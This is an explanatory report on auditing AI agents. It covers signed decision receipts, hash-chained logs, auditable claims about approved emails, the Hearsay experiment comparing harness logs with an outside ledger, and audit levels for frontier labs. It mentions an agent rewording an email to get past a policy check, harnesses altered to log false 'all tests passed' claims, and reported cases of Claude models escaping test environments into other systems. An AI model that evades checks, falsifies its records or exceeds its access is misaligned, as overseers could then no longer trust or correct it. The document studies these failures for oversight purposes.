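Verified training records make testing more efficient. Choi and colleagues argue that auditors can choose better tests when they know what data a model was trained on. For example, if the verified data include few borrowers over 70, the auditor can test the model on older applicants first, then use the hash to confirm that the bank is running the file that was tested. Some proposals for auditing the largest AI developers would require proof of how a model was trained for high assurance.

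## An agent's emails: checking one claim against runtime records

A verified training record cannot show which emails an AI agent sent last week, so an auditor has to use runtime records. Agents are harder to audit this way than scoring systems, because they act through many tools and often write the only account of what they did.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a statement a firm might make to its customers, "a person approves every external email", and identifies which records would show whether it is true. The method depends on how software records a check as it happens, and on what can go wrong with that record.

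### From a proposed action to a receipt

A firm can place a program called a policy decision point between an agent and its tools. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds. When it proposes to refund $450, the check has four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the proposed call to the policy decision point.
2. The policy decision point compares the call with the firm's rules and decides to allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person's approval.
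3. It stores a record of the input, the result of every rule, the policy version, the decision and a unique number for the request.
4. The agent's software receives the decision and runs the call only if the answer is "allow".

If the policy decision point signs the record, the record becomes a decision receipt, which an outsider can check without contacting the firm. Farley (2026) proposes a common format for these receipts in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In one example, an agent tries to use a tool named "delete_database". The receipt records the decision (deny), the reason (the agent's trust level was too low), the time and a hash of the policy in force.

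The draft makes the policy hash optional. Without it, an auditor could confirm that the software refused the call but couldn't tell which version of the rules it applied. Even with the hash, the auditor needs a copy of the policy, because a hash can only confirm that a document is the right one.

Records of blocked actions are as useful to an auditor as records of approved ones. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the content and then gets a person's approval. A log of sent emails would contain only the final version, so the auditor could not tell whether the agent had reworded it to get past the check.

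A receipt for a decision is also easy to mistake for proof that the action happened. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes separate records for the decision, the instruction to carry it out, the execution and the effect. Each step can succeed without the next one happening. For the refund, the records would cover whether the policy allowed it, whether the payment system received the order, whether the payment went out and whether the money arrived.

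### Hash chains and checkpoints

Shaw's system stores each customer organisation's decisions in a hash chain, which links every entry to the one before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number *i* in a fixed format, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes and no longer fits the rest of the chain. Checking a long chain is quick. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a similar system and reports verifying a log of 100 million events in just over four minutes.

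A hash chain does not protect a log from someone who controls both the log and its software, because that person can edit entry 500 and recalculate every later hash. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If an engineer deletes the last 40 of 1,000 entries, the remaining 960 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genome design, explains that a checker with no outside information cannot distinguish a shortened log from one that was always short.

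Outside checkpoints close most of this gap. The firm lodges a hash with an outsider, as the bank could every evening, and also reports the number of entries. If the outsider has noted 1,000 entries, a log with 960 fails the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), on an authorisation service for agents, suggests lodging the latest hash in storage that allows additions but no changes. Entries made since the last checkpoint remain exposed, and Shaw's system sometimes had several hundred of them.

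Often no outside organisation holds the checkpoints. The BioFirewall software can export its latest hash, but its makers do not run a store with a second party, and Arslan designed outside checkpoints for Janus but did not build them. A buyer should ask who holds the checkpoints, because a chain kept entirely inside a vendor's systems offers little protection against the vendor.

The aiAuthZ design lets an operator delete personal data without invalidating the hash chain. The chain covers hashes of the sensitive content, while the content itself is stored in encrypted fields that the operator can erase when the retention period ends.

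All these techniques protect a log's integrity but not its completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder it describes protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do. Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity in four levels, from no protection to digital signatures, but a log at the top level could still omit half of what an agent did.

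### No action without a record

Entries can go missing without any dishonesty. Suppose the policy decision point allows the $450 refund, the agent pays it, and the database crashes before writing the decision to disk. After a restart, the chain still verifies, even though it has no record of the refund.

Shaw's system prevents this by saving each decision to disk before answering the agent. If it cannot save the decision, it returns an error, and the agent either does not act ("fail closed") or goes ahead and leaves a gap marker, a note that the call ran without a decision ("fail open"). The firm chooses the setting in advance, but the default is to fail open, so a firm that never changes it does not get the full guarantee.

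Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that every design must either wait for the disk or accept that a crash may erase the evidence. Beshane's prototype therefore issues signed receipts that record whether the system waited. In the main test, waiting raised the median time from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds and reduced the rate from about 27,000 requests per second to about 242.

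Shaw's complete system took a median of 28 milliseconds per decision at low load, and writing the record accounted for about 45% of the server's time. One customer organisation could get about 58 decisions per second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a check with a tamper-evident record. The two tests were designed differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the systems.

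Nobody would notice such a delay in an email, but a bank checking thousands of payments per second would have to divide the work among many chains and keep the database close to the policy decision point. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, output fell to about one decision per second.

### How the record held up when things broke

Shaw tested the system under 13 kinds of fault, including a crashed database, a broken network connection and a full disk. Shaw ran the test 70 times, five for each fault and five with no fault. Clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. A program compared the clients' own records with the chain and found each of those decisions there exactly once.

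To confirm that the checker could detect a loss, Shaw set the database to report records as saved before they reached the disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed verification.

By the rule of three, no losses among 125,112 decisions would give an upper limit of about 0.002% on the loss rate. Shaw cautions against that reading because the risk is concentrated in the moments around each fault. Counting each of the 75 injected faults as one trial gives a limit of about 4%, which is much weaker evidence but still useful.

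The faults also left the chain with 287 decisions for requests that got no answer and another 4,548 that reached clients after a two-second deadline. A fail-closed agent would have given up on those calls, so an auditor who added up the allowed refunds would overstate what the firm had paid. In a further test of 17,810 calls, no fail-closed agent acted without a recorded permission.

Shaw built both the system and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and tested accidental failures rather than deliberate tampering. Shaw also assumed that every call passed through the policy decision point.

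### Rewriting the claim

Zhao and colleagues do not assume that every action passes through a recorded route. In their example, a firm's agent summarises documents from one case folder and emails them to people outside the firm. They constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the example shows how to reason from evidence but provides no measurements.

The firm's statement, "a person approves every external email", gives an auditor no period to examine and no definition of approval. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

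| Element | The firm's claim about March |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
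| Decision rule | The conditions for each of the three verdicts below |

A grant is a permission that the authorisation server issues to the agent. The mail gateway is the server that every outgoing email must pass through, and it itself calculates the hash of each attachment.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. It also leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without breaking P-7. A customer who sees only the verdict could easily miss that.

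There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted.** The records establish that the agent sent at least one email in March that broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the period in which someone could have issued one.
- **Supported.** The evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable.** The evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

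The method follows the structure of ISAE 3000 but leaves out sampling and materiality, so 60 correct emails chosen at random from 3,000 would not support the claim, although an accountant might base an opinion on the same sample.

### Five sets of evidence

In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. The settings include an approval step and let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor could criticise that permission as too broad, but can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because the settings show what the agent could do, not what it sent.

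**In State B, the three records match.** The authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for the recipient and attachment of email tx-19. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery one second after that, with a matching hash. This email met the policy, but to support the claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March in the same way.

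**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to press@example.net. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under Alvarez's account but lists no grant. The gateway logged the delivery. The authorisation server's log is complete and has no grant that covers the email, so this one email contradicts the March claim.

The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so it is weaker evidence than a grant logged by a separate server. Zhao and colleagues cite an IETF draft, AIMS, which says such confirmations are not authorisation by themselves. AIMS replaced Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) after a working group adopted it.

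Alvarez may still have read the email and clicked "yes". If so, the firm's original sentence, taken in its everyday sense, was true of this email even though the email broke P-7. The auditor should report that the email broke the written policy, without suggesting that nobody looked at it.

**State D: a lost log.** For tx-31, the agent's log contains no grant and no identifier linking it to other records. The firm also lost the authorisation server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict for this email is undecidable because the lost log could have recorded a grant. The auditor should report the loss separately as a record-keeping failure.

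**State E: a valid log and an extra email.** The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check. It records three external emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant matching the fourth email, but the claim covers only emails the agent sent. The verdict for that email is therefore undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

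The last case would have been easier if the claim had covered every email from the account, because the auditor would not have needed to know who sent the fourth one. With a complete log of grants, that email would have contradicted the claim. A firm that wants a checkable claim should therefore give the agent an account that nobody else can use.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

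Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of care in reading the agent's log would be enough. Their argument compares two possible histories of the same month:

1. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. The claim is true.
2. In the other, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The claim is false.
3. The log contains *a* and *b* in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has exactly the same evidence.
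4. A fixed decision rule must give the same verdict on the same evidence.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log that appears to show full compliance, because the agent could always have sent another email without logging it. Signatures do not help, since leaving out *c* changes none of the entries the agent signed. An outside checkpoint doesn't help either if the agent omitted *c* before the checkpoint.

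The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. Finally, it assumes that when an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

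The assumption about invented actions is open to challenge, since the Hearsay experiment planted false entries in agents' logs as well as removing real ones. Dropping the assumption would only add possible histories, so the impossibility result would still hold. But it would weaken the finding in State C, which relies on the agent's own log to show that the agent, not a person using its account, sent the email to the press.

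Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records show that the agent sent tx-23 and the complete log of grants contains no grant for it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records, even if the auditor has lost the evidence for every other email in March. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every email in March, including any that the agent did not log.

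This asymmetry gives a vendor with something to hide a reason to keep poor records, because a verdict of "undecidable" is less embarrassing than one of "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant evidence. A buyer can remove much of the advantage of poor records by treating an undecidable claim as one the vendor has failed to support.

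### A second writer

The mail gateway is outside the audited system's control and keeps its own record of the agent's emails. An auditor compares this record with the agent's log, looking for emails that the agent sent but did not log and for logged emails that were never sent.

A second record is necessary but may not be sufficient. If the agent can also send documents through a website or a personal mail account, the gateway will not record them. The firm has to block those routes or find another system that records what is sent through them.

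Independence is also a matter of degree. The same firm owns all three logs in the example, and the gateway counts as independent because a different team runs it. This separation protects well against a faulty agent but less well against a firm that wants to mislead its customers, since one executive could ask both teams to delete an entry. For a sample of emails, the recipients' mail servers would provide better evidence, just as the credit bureau's count of enquiries does for the bank's log.

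Second records also create another store of sensitive data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For P-7, the gateway could record the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash without keeping the document.

The record of approval must also identify what the person approved. Arslan found that Janus, which had passed its own audit, linked a person's approval to an attempt at a task and not to the specific proposal, so an approval for 100 counted for a different proposal for 1,000,000. Arslan's first fix still left five ways around it. P-7 guards against such mismatches by requiring each grant to name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The firm could go further by having the gateway check the grant before delivering the email.

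### Whether signed logs or Article 12 are enough

A signature cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, as Zhao and colleagues argue and the proof confirms. A signed, tamper-evident log is therefore not enough for an auditor, though vendors may claim it is. A single signed entry can still help to contradict a claim. A buyer who reads "tamper-proof logs" in a brochure should ask which records, if any, are written by something other than the agent.

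A firm could comply with the logging requirement in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act and still be unable to support its statement about emails. In response to the view that this logging will be enough, Zhao and colleagues point out that the article requires systems to be able to record events but does not specify which records, by which writers, would settle a particular claim. This is only a limited criticism of the article, because it requires logs for other purposes.

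They also consider whether a person should approve every action separately. They worry that clicking "yes" hundreds of times may increase automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a computer proposes. A single approval for a limited batch is just as checkable, but it may not lead to more careful reading, because a person can approve 40 attachments at once without opening any of them.

### What no log shows

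Zhao and colleagues apply the same method to other common claims. In each case, some part of what a reader might want to know remains out of reach:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers of the model, tools and controls in the run's log, matched with the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
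| "Every external action is logged." | The agent's log, matched in both directions with a second writer's record | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
| "Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions." | The version tested, a repeat of the test, and results for each data source beside a trivial method | Whether the result applies to a new deployment |

Comparing a tool with the trivial method in the last row can show how much the tool adds. On one test of tools for spotting excessive permissions, a set of security rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a method that flagged every case scored 0.601.

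Some policies are hard to check because they depend on meaning. A program can compare a recipient's address with a grant, but a rule such as "disclose no identifying information" requires someone to judge the text. Software can also apply a clear rule correctly to a wrong input. Arslan tested Janus on a lending task with 50 invented applications. In one run, the model approved six loans above the lender's limit. Janus blocked all six, while an agent without the check paid them. But Janus checked the amount that the model declared, so if the model misread a request for 40,000 as 4,000, every check would approve 4,000 and the log would record that amount.

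Even with a complete set of grants, the auditor could not be sure what Alvarez understood. The server can record that someone signed in to Alvarez's account and approved a particular file for a particular recipient, but not whether Alvarez opened the file, noticed a client's name on page 12 or realised that the address belonged to a newspaper. An investigator would have to interview Alvarez, and a court would still have to decide who was legally responsible.

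## The Hearsay experiment: can an outsider check an agent's log

Zhao and colleagues proved that an agent's own log cannot support a claim about everything the agent did, but they ran no agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents several hundred times to find out how much a reader can learn from such a log and how much a second record adds. The title refers to the legal rule that a party cannot use its own out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true.

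The experiment is about the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and usually writes its log.

### Tasks, runs and readers

The agents worked on 14 programming tasks. Eight recreate faults from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changes files anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The experiment used five open-source harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

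The agents used models from three companies. The 140 primary runs, which covered every task twice on every harness, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Another 140 runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro. A further 84 runs on three of the harnesses, and later 56 on the other two, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Each run took place in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Separate software recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. The team therefore had a record of each run that did not depend on the harness.

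Readers who had not seen the runs then examined the harnesses' logs. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it was working on, say whether it had fixed the fault, and quote the passages that supported the answer. Human volunteers did smaller parts of the same work.

In a separate test, readers had to say whether anyone had altered a log. A script copied logs and made one change to each copy, by deleting an entry, rewriting one or adding a false one. This produced 115 pairs of clean and altered logs, and the readers judged each log separately.

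### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

Dai and colleagues also surveyed the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including the five harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. None had one, though three partly met this standard. Cline, for example, keeps an append-only audit log but rewrites or deletes its session records in normal use.

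For the survey, Claude Sonnet 5 judged each framework three times on each question and had to quote the file and line behind every judgement. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the work and also found no framework that passed. Two people rechecked 33 judgements and agreed with 26 (79%), just short of the team's 80% target. None of the 33 concerned tamper-evident logs, so the finding that no framework passed rests on two AI models' reading of the code, although anyone can look up the lines they quoted.

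The survey describes the software as its developers published it, but a firm can put a mail gateway or a policy decision point around any of these frameworks to get a second record. The 16 frameworks also represent the market poorly. Claude Code is missing because its source code is not public, and four of the projects had almost stopped changing by 2026.

### A valid hash chain over a false log

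To test whether a seal would help, Dai and colleagues modified aider so that it wrote false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph in which the agent appeared to say it had rerun every test and all had passed. A hash chain over the log verified in all 28 runs.

That result was unsurprising, because a hash chain protects only what reaches it. Claude's response as a reader of the false logs was harder to predict. When asked only to explain the run, Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. It rejected all 14 logs when the team asked directly whether each was faithful, and it identified the false paragraph every time.

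The direct question also led Claude to reject 5 of 13 honest logs. It rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, which is not a much higher rate. DeepSeek rejected 11 of 14 honest logs and 11 of 14 with the invented paragraph, so its answers did not distinguish between the two.

SWE-agent's logs had gaps that nobody had planted. The harness accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, or added a setting that SWE-agent does not allow, the harness rejected the call, notified the model, and saved neither the call nor the rejection. Of the 412 tool calls the model sent, 37 were missing from the logs, and 19 of the 28 runs were missing at least one. The team could not explain two of the 37.

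The refused calls never ran, so those logs were not wrong about what the agent did, but they would not show an investigator what it had tried to do. Of 365 unaltered logs from the three main sets of runs, 33 had a missing or mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

### What readers could work out

An agent's log is useful for finding out what went wrong. For the primary runs, readers received the log and, from the experimenters, the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. Claude named the right fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, they did so in 17%, 3% and 14%.

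A majority vote of three AI graders decided which answers were right. The team adopted this rule after seeing the grades, and the figures would have been 72%, 59% and 49% under the strictest grader alone. Claude was also reading runs that its own model had driven, but it still named the fault in 83% of the runs DeepSeek drove and 88% of the first 84 that GPT-5.5 drove. Five volunteers read one run of each of the 14 tasks, and a majority named the fault in 11.

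The AI readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. A program identified the source of each quoted passage. It counted a quotation as corroborated if the passage was recorded output, such as a tool's result, or came from outside the harness, but not if the agent had written it. In one log, the program counted a tool's output showing that a test file had not changed, but not the agent's next message, which said that all checks had passed.

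| Reader | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations the program counted as corroborated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.7% | 68.8% | 17.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 41.1% | 55.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.0% | 48.4% | 45.6 points |

Even the middle column overstates how much an outsider could check, because the harness had written most of that output. Only 16% to 22% of quotations came from text the harness had not written, and all of that text was in the two files from the experimenters, which a reader with only the log would not have had.

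Five volunteers checked the program's classification of a sample of 100 quotations and agreed with it on 82. They could not find ten of the other 18 in the log. They would have attributed seven of the remaining eight to the agent, and reclassifying those seven would make the readers' overconfidence slightly worse.

### Spotting an altered log

The table gives both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because a detection rate means little by itself. It then lists the detection rate for each kind of change. The human panel had twenty volunteers, and the majority of three verdicts decided each copy.

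| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Deleted entries | Rewritten entries | Invented entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini scored 85% on detection mostly because it was readier to call any log altered. If the false alarms are subtracted from the detections, Gemini and Claude both score 43.5 points. The experiment's design caused some of Gemini's false alarms. The team had replaced repeated text in some logs with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false alarms by about ten points.

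False alarms become a serious burden when altered logs are rare, because an auditor would have to investigate every flagged log. Suppose someone has altered 10 logs out of 1,000. At these rates, Claude would flag about 5 of the altered logs and about 52 unaltered ones. Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of the altered logs and about 413 unaltered ones.

Deleted entries were generally harder to spot than invented ones, because a deletion may leave nothing in the log that looks wrong. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the logs with a deletion, barely more than the 20% of clean logs it flagged. The human panel missed most changes of every kind. Its members were acquaintances of the researchers, not trained auditors, so professionals might do better.

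The alterations were deliberately subtle, and cruder tampering would be easier to catch. Before the test, the team showed Claude each pair side by side and kept repairing the script until Claude could no longer pick out the altered copy reliably. In the final round, Claude was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues then used the sandbox's separate record as a second writer. They call this record the ledger. One part of it logs the text that passes between the harness and the model, and another logs the programs that run and the files that change. A program splits the harness's log and the ledger into passages and compares them in both directions:

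missing from the log = L − R

unsupported by the ledger = R − (L ∪ E)

Here L is the set of passages from the conversation with the model that the ledger holds, R is the set of passages in the harness's log, and E is text the harness is allowed to write without sending it to the model. The minus sign removes any passage that is also in the set after it. A deleted reply appears on the first list and an invented paragraph on the second. A rewritten passage can appear on both, with its old wording on the first and its new wording on the second.

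These are the accountants' tests of completeness and occurrence, applied to every passage instead of a sample. The core of the system is about 230 lines of code. Each harness also needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting its log, and some need a list of exemptions for the text in E.

| Logs tested | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, modified to write false logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
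| Primary runs, with the clean copy available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not comparable |
| DeepSeek's runs, each log read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5's runs on three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5's later runs on cline and opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The primary runs are the weakest test because the team wrote its rules while looking at those logs. The team held out the logs from DeepSeek's runs when it wrote the rules for splitting logs, but it added some exemptions after seeing them. With only the exemptions the team had named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs instead of one.

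That objection doesn't apply to the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The program reported missing passages in 15 of SWE-agent's clean logs, but these were not false alarms, because the harness had dropped calls from those logs. By the formula for a clean audit sample, zero false alarms in 84 logs gives an upper limit of about 3.5% on the false-alarm rate. The true limit is somewhat higher because the runs repeat the same 14 tasks.

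The figure of 52 out of 56 needs correcting because it includes five deletions that the team could count only after decoding opencode's database. The scoring script the team had registered in advance could not read that database properly and found only 3 of opencode's 8 deletions, so the result under the original plan was 47 of 56.

A rule that never flags a clean log might be too lenient. To check this, the team compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged every one.

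Giving the ledger to the AI readers helped much less than giving it to the program. The readers named the fault about as often as they had without it. The share of corroborated quotations, which the team had chosen in advance to measure the ledger's value, rose by 5.3 percentage points for Claude and fell slightly for the other two. Most of the readers' quotations from the ledger were again the agent's own words.

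### Changes that the ledger misses

One of the two alterations missed in the 84-run test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the ledger has no copy of it, and the exemptions allow for the missing copy. This gap matters because the last test result is often the one a reader cares about most.

The program also accepts a genuine sentence that the harness has copied to a second place, because the sentence is already in L. The team gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add 100 false entries that would pass. All 65 with new wording failed, and all 35 that reused a genuine sentence passed. A stricter version, which lets each passage in the ledger support only one passage in the log, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs that the original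 version had passed.

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues modified mini-SWE-agent to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger's copy of the conversation then contained the false result too, but the sandbox had also recorded each program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The substitution took effect in 11 of 14 runs, and the exit codes exposed all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

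In two of those runs, the fault remained at the end. Claude correctly reported both as unfixed when it had only the log, but reported both as fixed once it also had the ledger. An auditor who reads a second record for reassurance, without comparing it with what the programs did, could make the same mistake.

### Who controls the sandbox

The method assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model except through the logging software. Nothing enforced this in the primary runs. For GPT-5.5's runs, the team gave the ledger's two parts separate database accounts and confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging software. No harness connected by any other route.

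The operator, who runs the sandbox and owns the database, could still rewrite everything. To check for this, the team asked the model's provider for its stored copies of the 708 model calls in the 84 runs. All 708 matched the ledger exactly. For the later runs on cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and those matched too.

The provider's copies are the best evidence in the experiment for anyone who distrusts the operator, because the provider is a separate company with no part in running the agent. However, they cover only the conversation with the model. The team also collected them within a day, and the provider may have deleted them by the time an auditor arrives a year later.

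The logging software typically added only about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs only slightly more space than the logs it checks, but the team's version took up 2.78 times as much because it kept a copy each time a harness rewrote its file. The ledger also duplicates everything the harness sends to the model, including any customer details.

### Predictions that failed

Dai and colleagues registered their predictions before each experiment and published the outcomes. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written and 11 failed. The other three held only in part or depended on something that did not happen.

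Some of the team's predictions failed because the results were better for the logs or the agents than expected. The team expected readers to detect alterations at close to chance, but all three AI models did better. It also expected at least half of the runs with falsified test results to end with the fault unfixed, but the agents repaired the fault in 12 of 14. Other results were worse for the ledger than predicted. In an early test on held-out logs from four harnesses, the team predicted that the program would find at least 90% of invented entries, but it found 29 of 34, or 85%.

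The larger uncertainty is how often harnesses write false logs in practice. The researchers made all the alterations themselves, one per log, so the experiment measures how well each method catches tampering but not how common it is. In the unaltered logs, the comparison found mostly harmless bookkeeping differences, apart from SWE-agent's dropped calls and a few similar gaps.

### An auditor who is offered a log

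*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to protect their logs and make tampering evident. A firm could do that with a hash chain and still hand over a log like aider's.

An auditor who has only the harness's log can use it to understand a run and decide what to investigate, but reading it carefully is a poor test of whether it is true. If there is a second record, a program should compare the two in both directions, using rules and exemptions that the auditor has seen and fixed in advance. The exemptions need particular attention because they determine where a false entry could pass.

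Auditors of US listed companies already follow similar rules under *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence from their regulator, the PCAOB. When a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor should find out how the company received and stored it, and either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent a change. The same reasoning applies when a firm hands over its model provider's copies of an agent's calls, though getting the copies directly from the provider would be better.

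If two sources conflict, the PCAOB standard requires the auditor to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. For SWE-agent, the auditor would have to trace the 37 missing calls to the harness's refusals and then ask what else the harness does not save.

### Logs kept by other systems

The hash-chain result applies beyond coding agents, as Shaw found with a policy decision point. The detection rates may not, because they come from short programming tasks in which the agent acted only inside one sandbox. An agent that sends emails or pays refunds acts on other companies' systems, so the second record has to come from a mail gateway or a payment provider.

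The bank's scoring software differs even more. An agent's harness usually sends messages to a separate model, and a logging program placed between them can record those messages. A scoring model may run inside the same program that writes the log, so there would be no messages to record. The bank's other sources, such as the credit bureau's list of enquiries, also describe the same events in different words and fields, so the auditor would have to match records by applicant and date instead of looking for identical text.

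The experiment also did not test how well people or AI models notice a false entry in a mostly numerical log, where an altered score of 512 may look as plausible as the true one. To measure the detection rate for such a log, the bank's auditor could plant known errors in a copy and count how many the comparison finds.

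## Audits of the largest AI developers: levels of assurance and the White House accord

An auditor who compares an agent's log with a second record can settle a claim about one system. The largest AI developers run many systems, including some only their own staff use, and change them often. In January 2026, a new nonprofit institute, AVERI, launched with a proposal for outsiders to audit such companies as a whole. In September, six companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors. Their promise leaves open most of what the proposal tries to specify, such as which records an auditor should see and who is qualified to examine them.

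### Why a finding about one model can mislead

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor itself. Its proposal concerns frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to test its public chatbot, and the auditor correctly finds that the chatbot's filters stop people from getting help with cyberattacks. AVERI's proposal describes four ways that finding could mislead someone who wants to know how safe the company is.

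The company may have riskier systems that the auditor never saw, such as an unfiltered research model or a version built for one customer. It may also change the chatbot after the test. Engineers can connect a new tool, loosen a filter or rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions without changing the model's weights, so the hash of the model file would stay the same even if the chatbot behaved differently.

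Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still help when other software breaks the task into many small steps. The company may also protect its public service well but leave the servers that store the weights exposed, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters.

AVERI wants auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models and the software around them. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so unexplained use may be a sign of a model the company has not disclosed. Interviews and records of decisions help auditors judge how far to trust other documents. A safety report, for example, is weaker evidence if its writer was under pressure to approve a release.

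Events in 2026 support this wide scope. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents during testing. An auditor who examined only the companies' public products could have missed all of these incidents.

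### Four levels of assurance

The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level the auditor sees more, stays longer and relies less on what the company says.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Records the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model from outside, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Company statements, including those about training |
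| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; safety documents, incident records and records of computing use | Repeating some of the company's tests; comparing written procedures with practice | Samples of training and test logs |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and staff | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of training |
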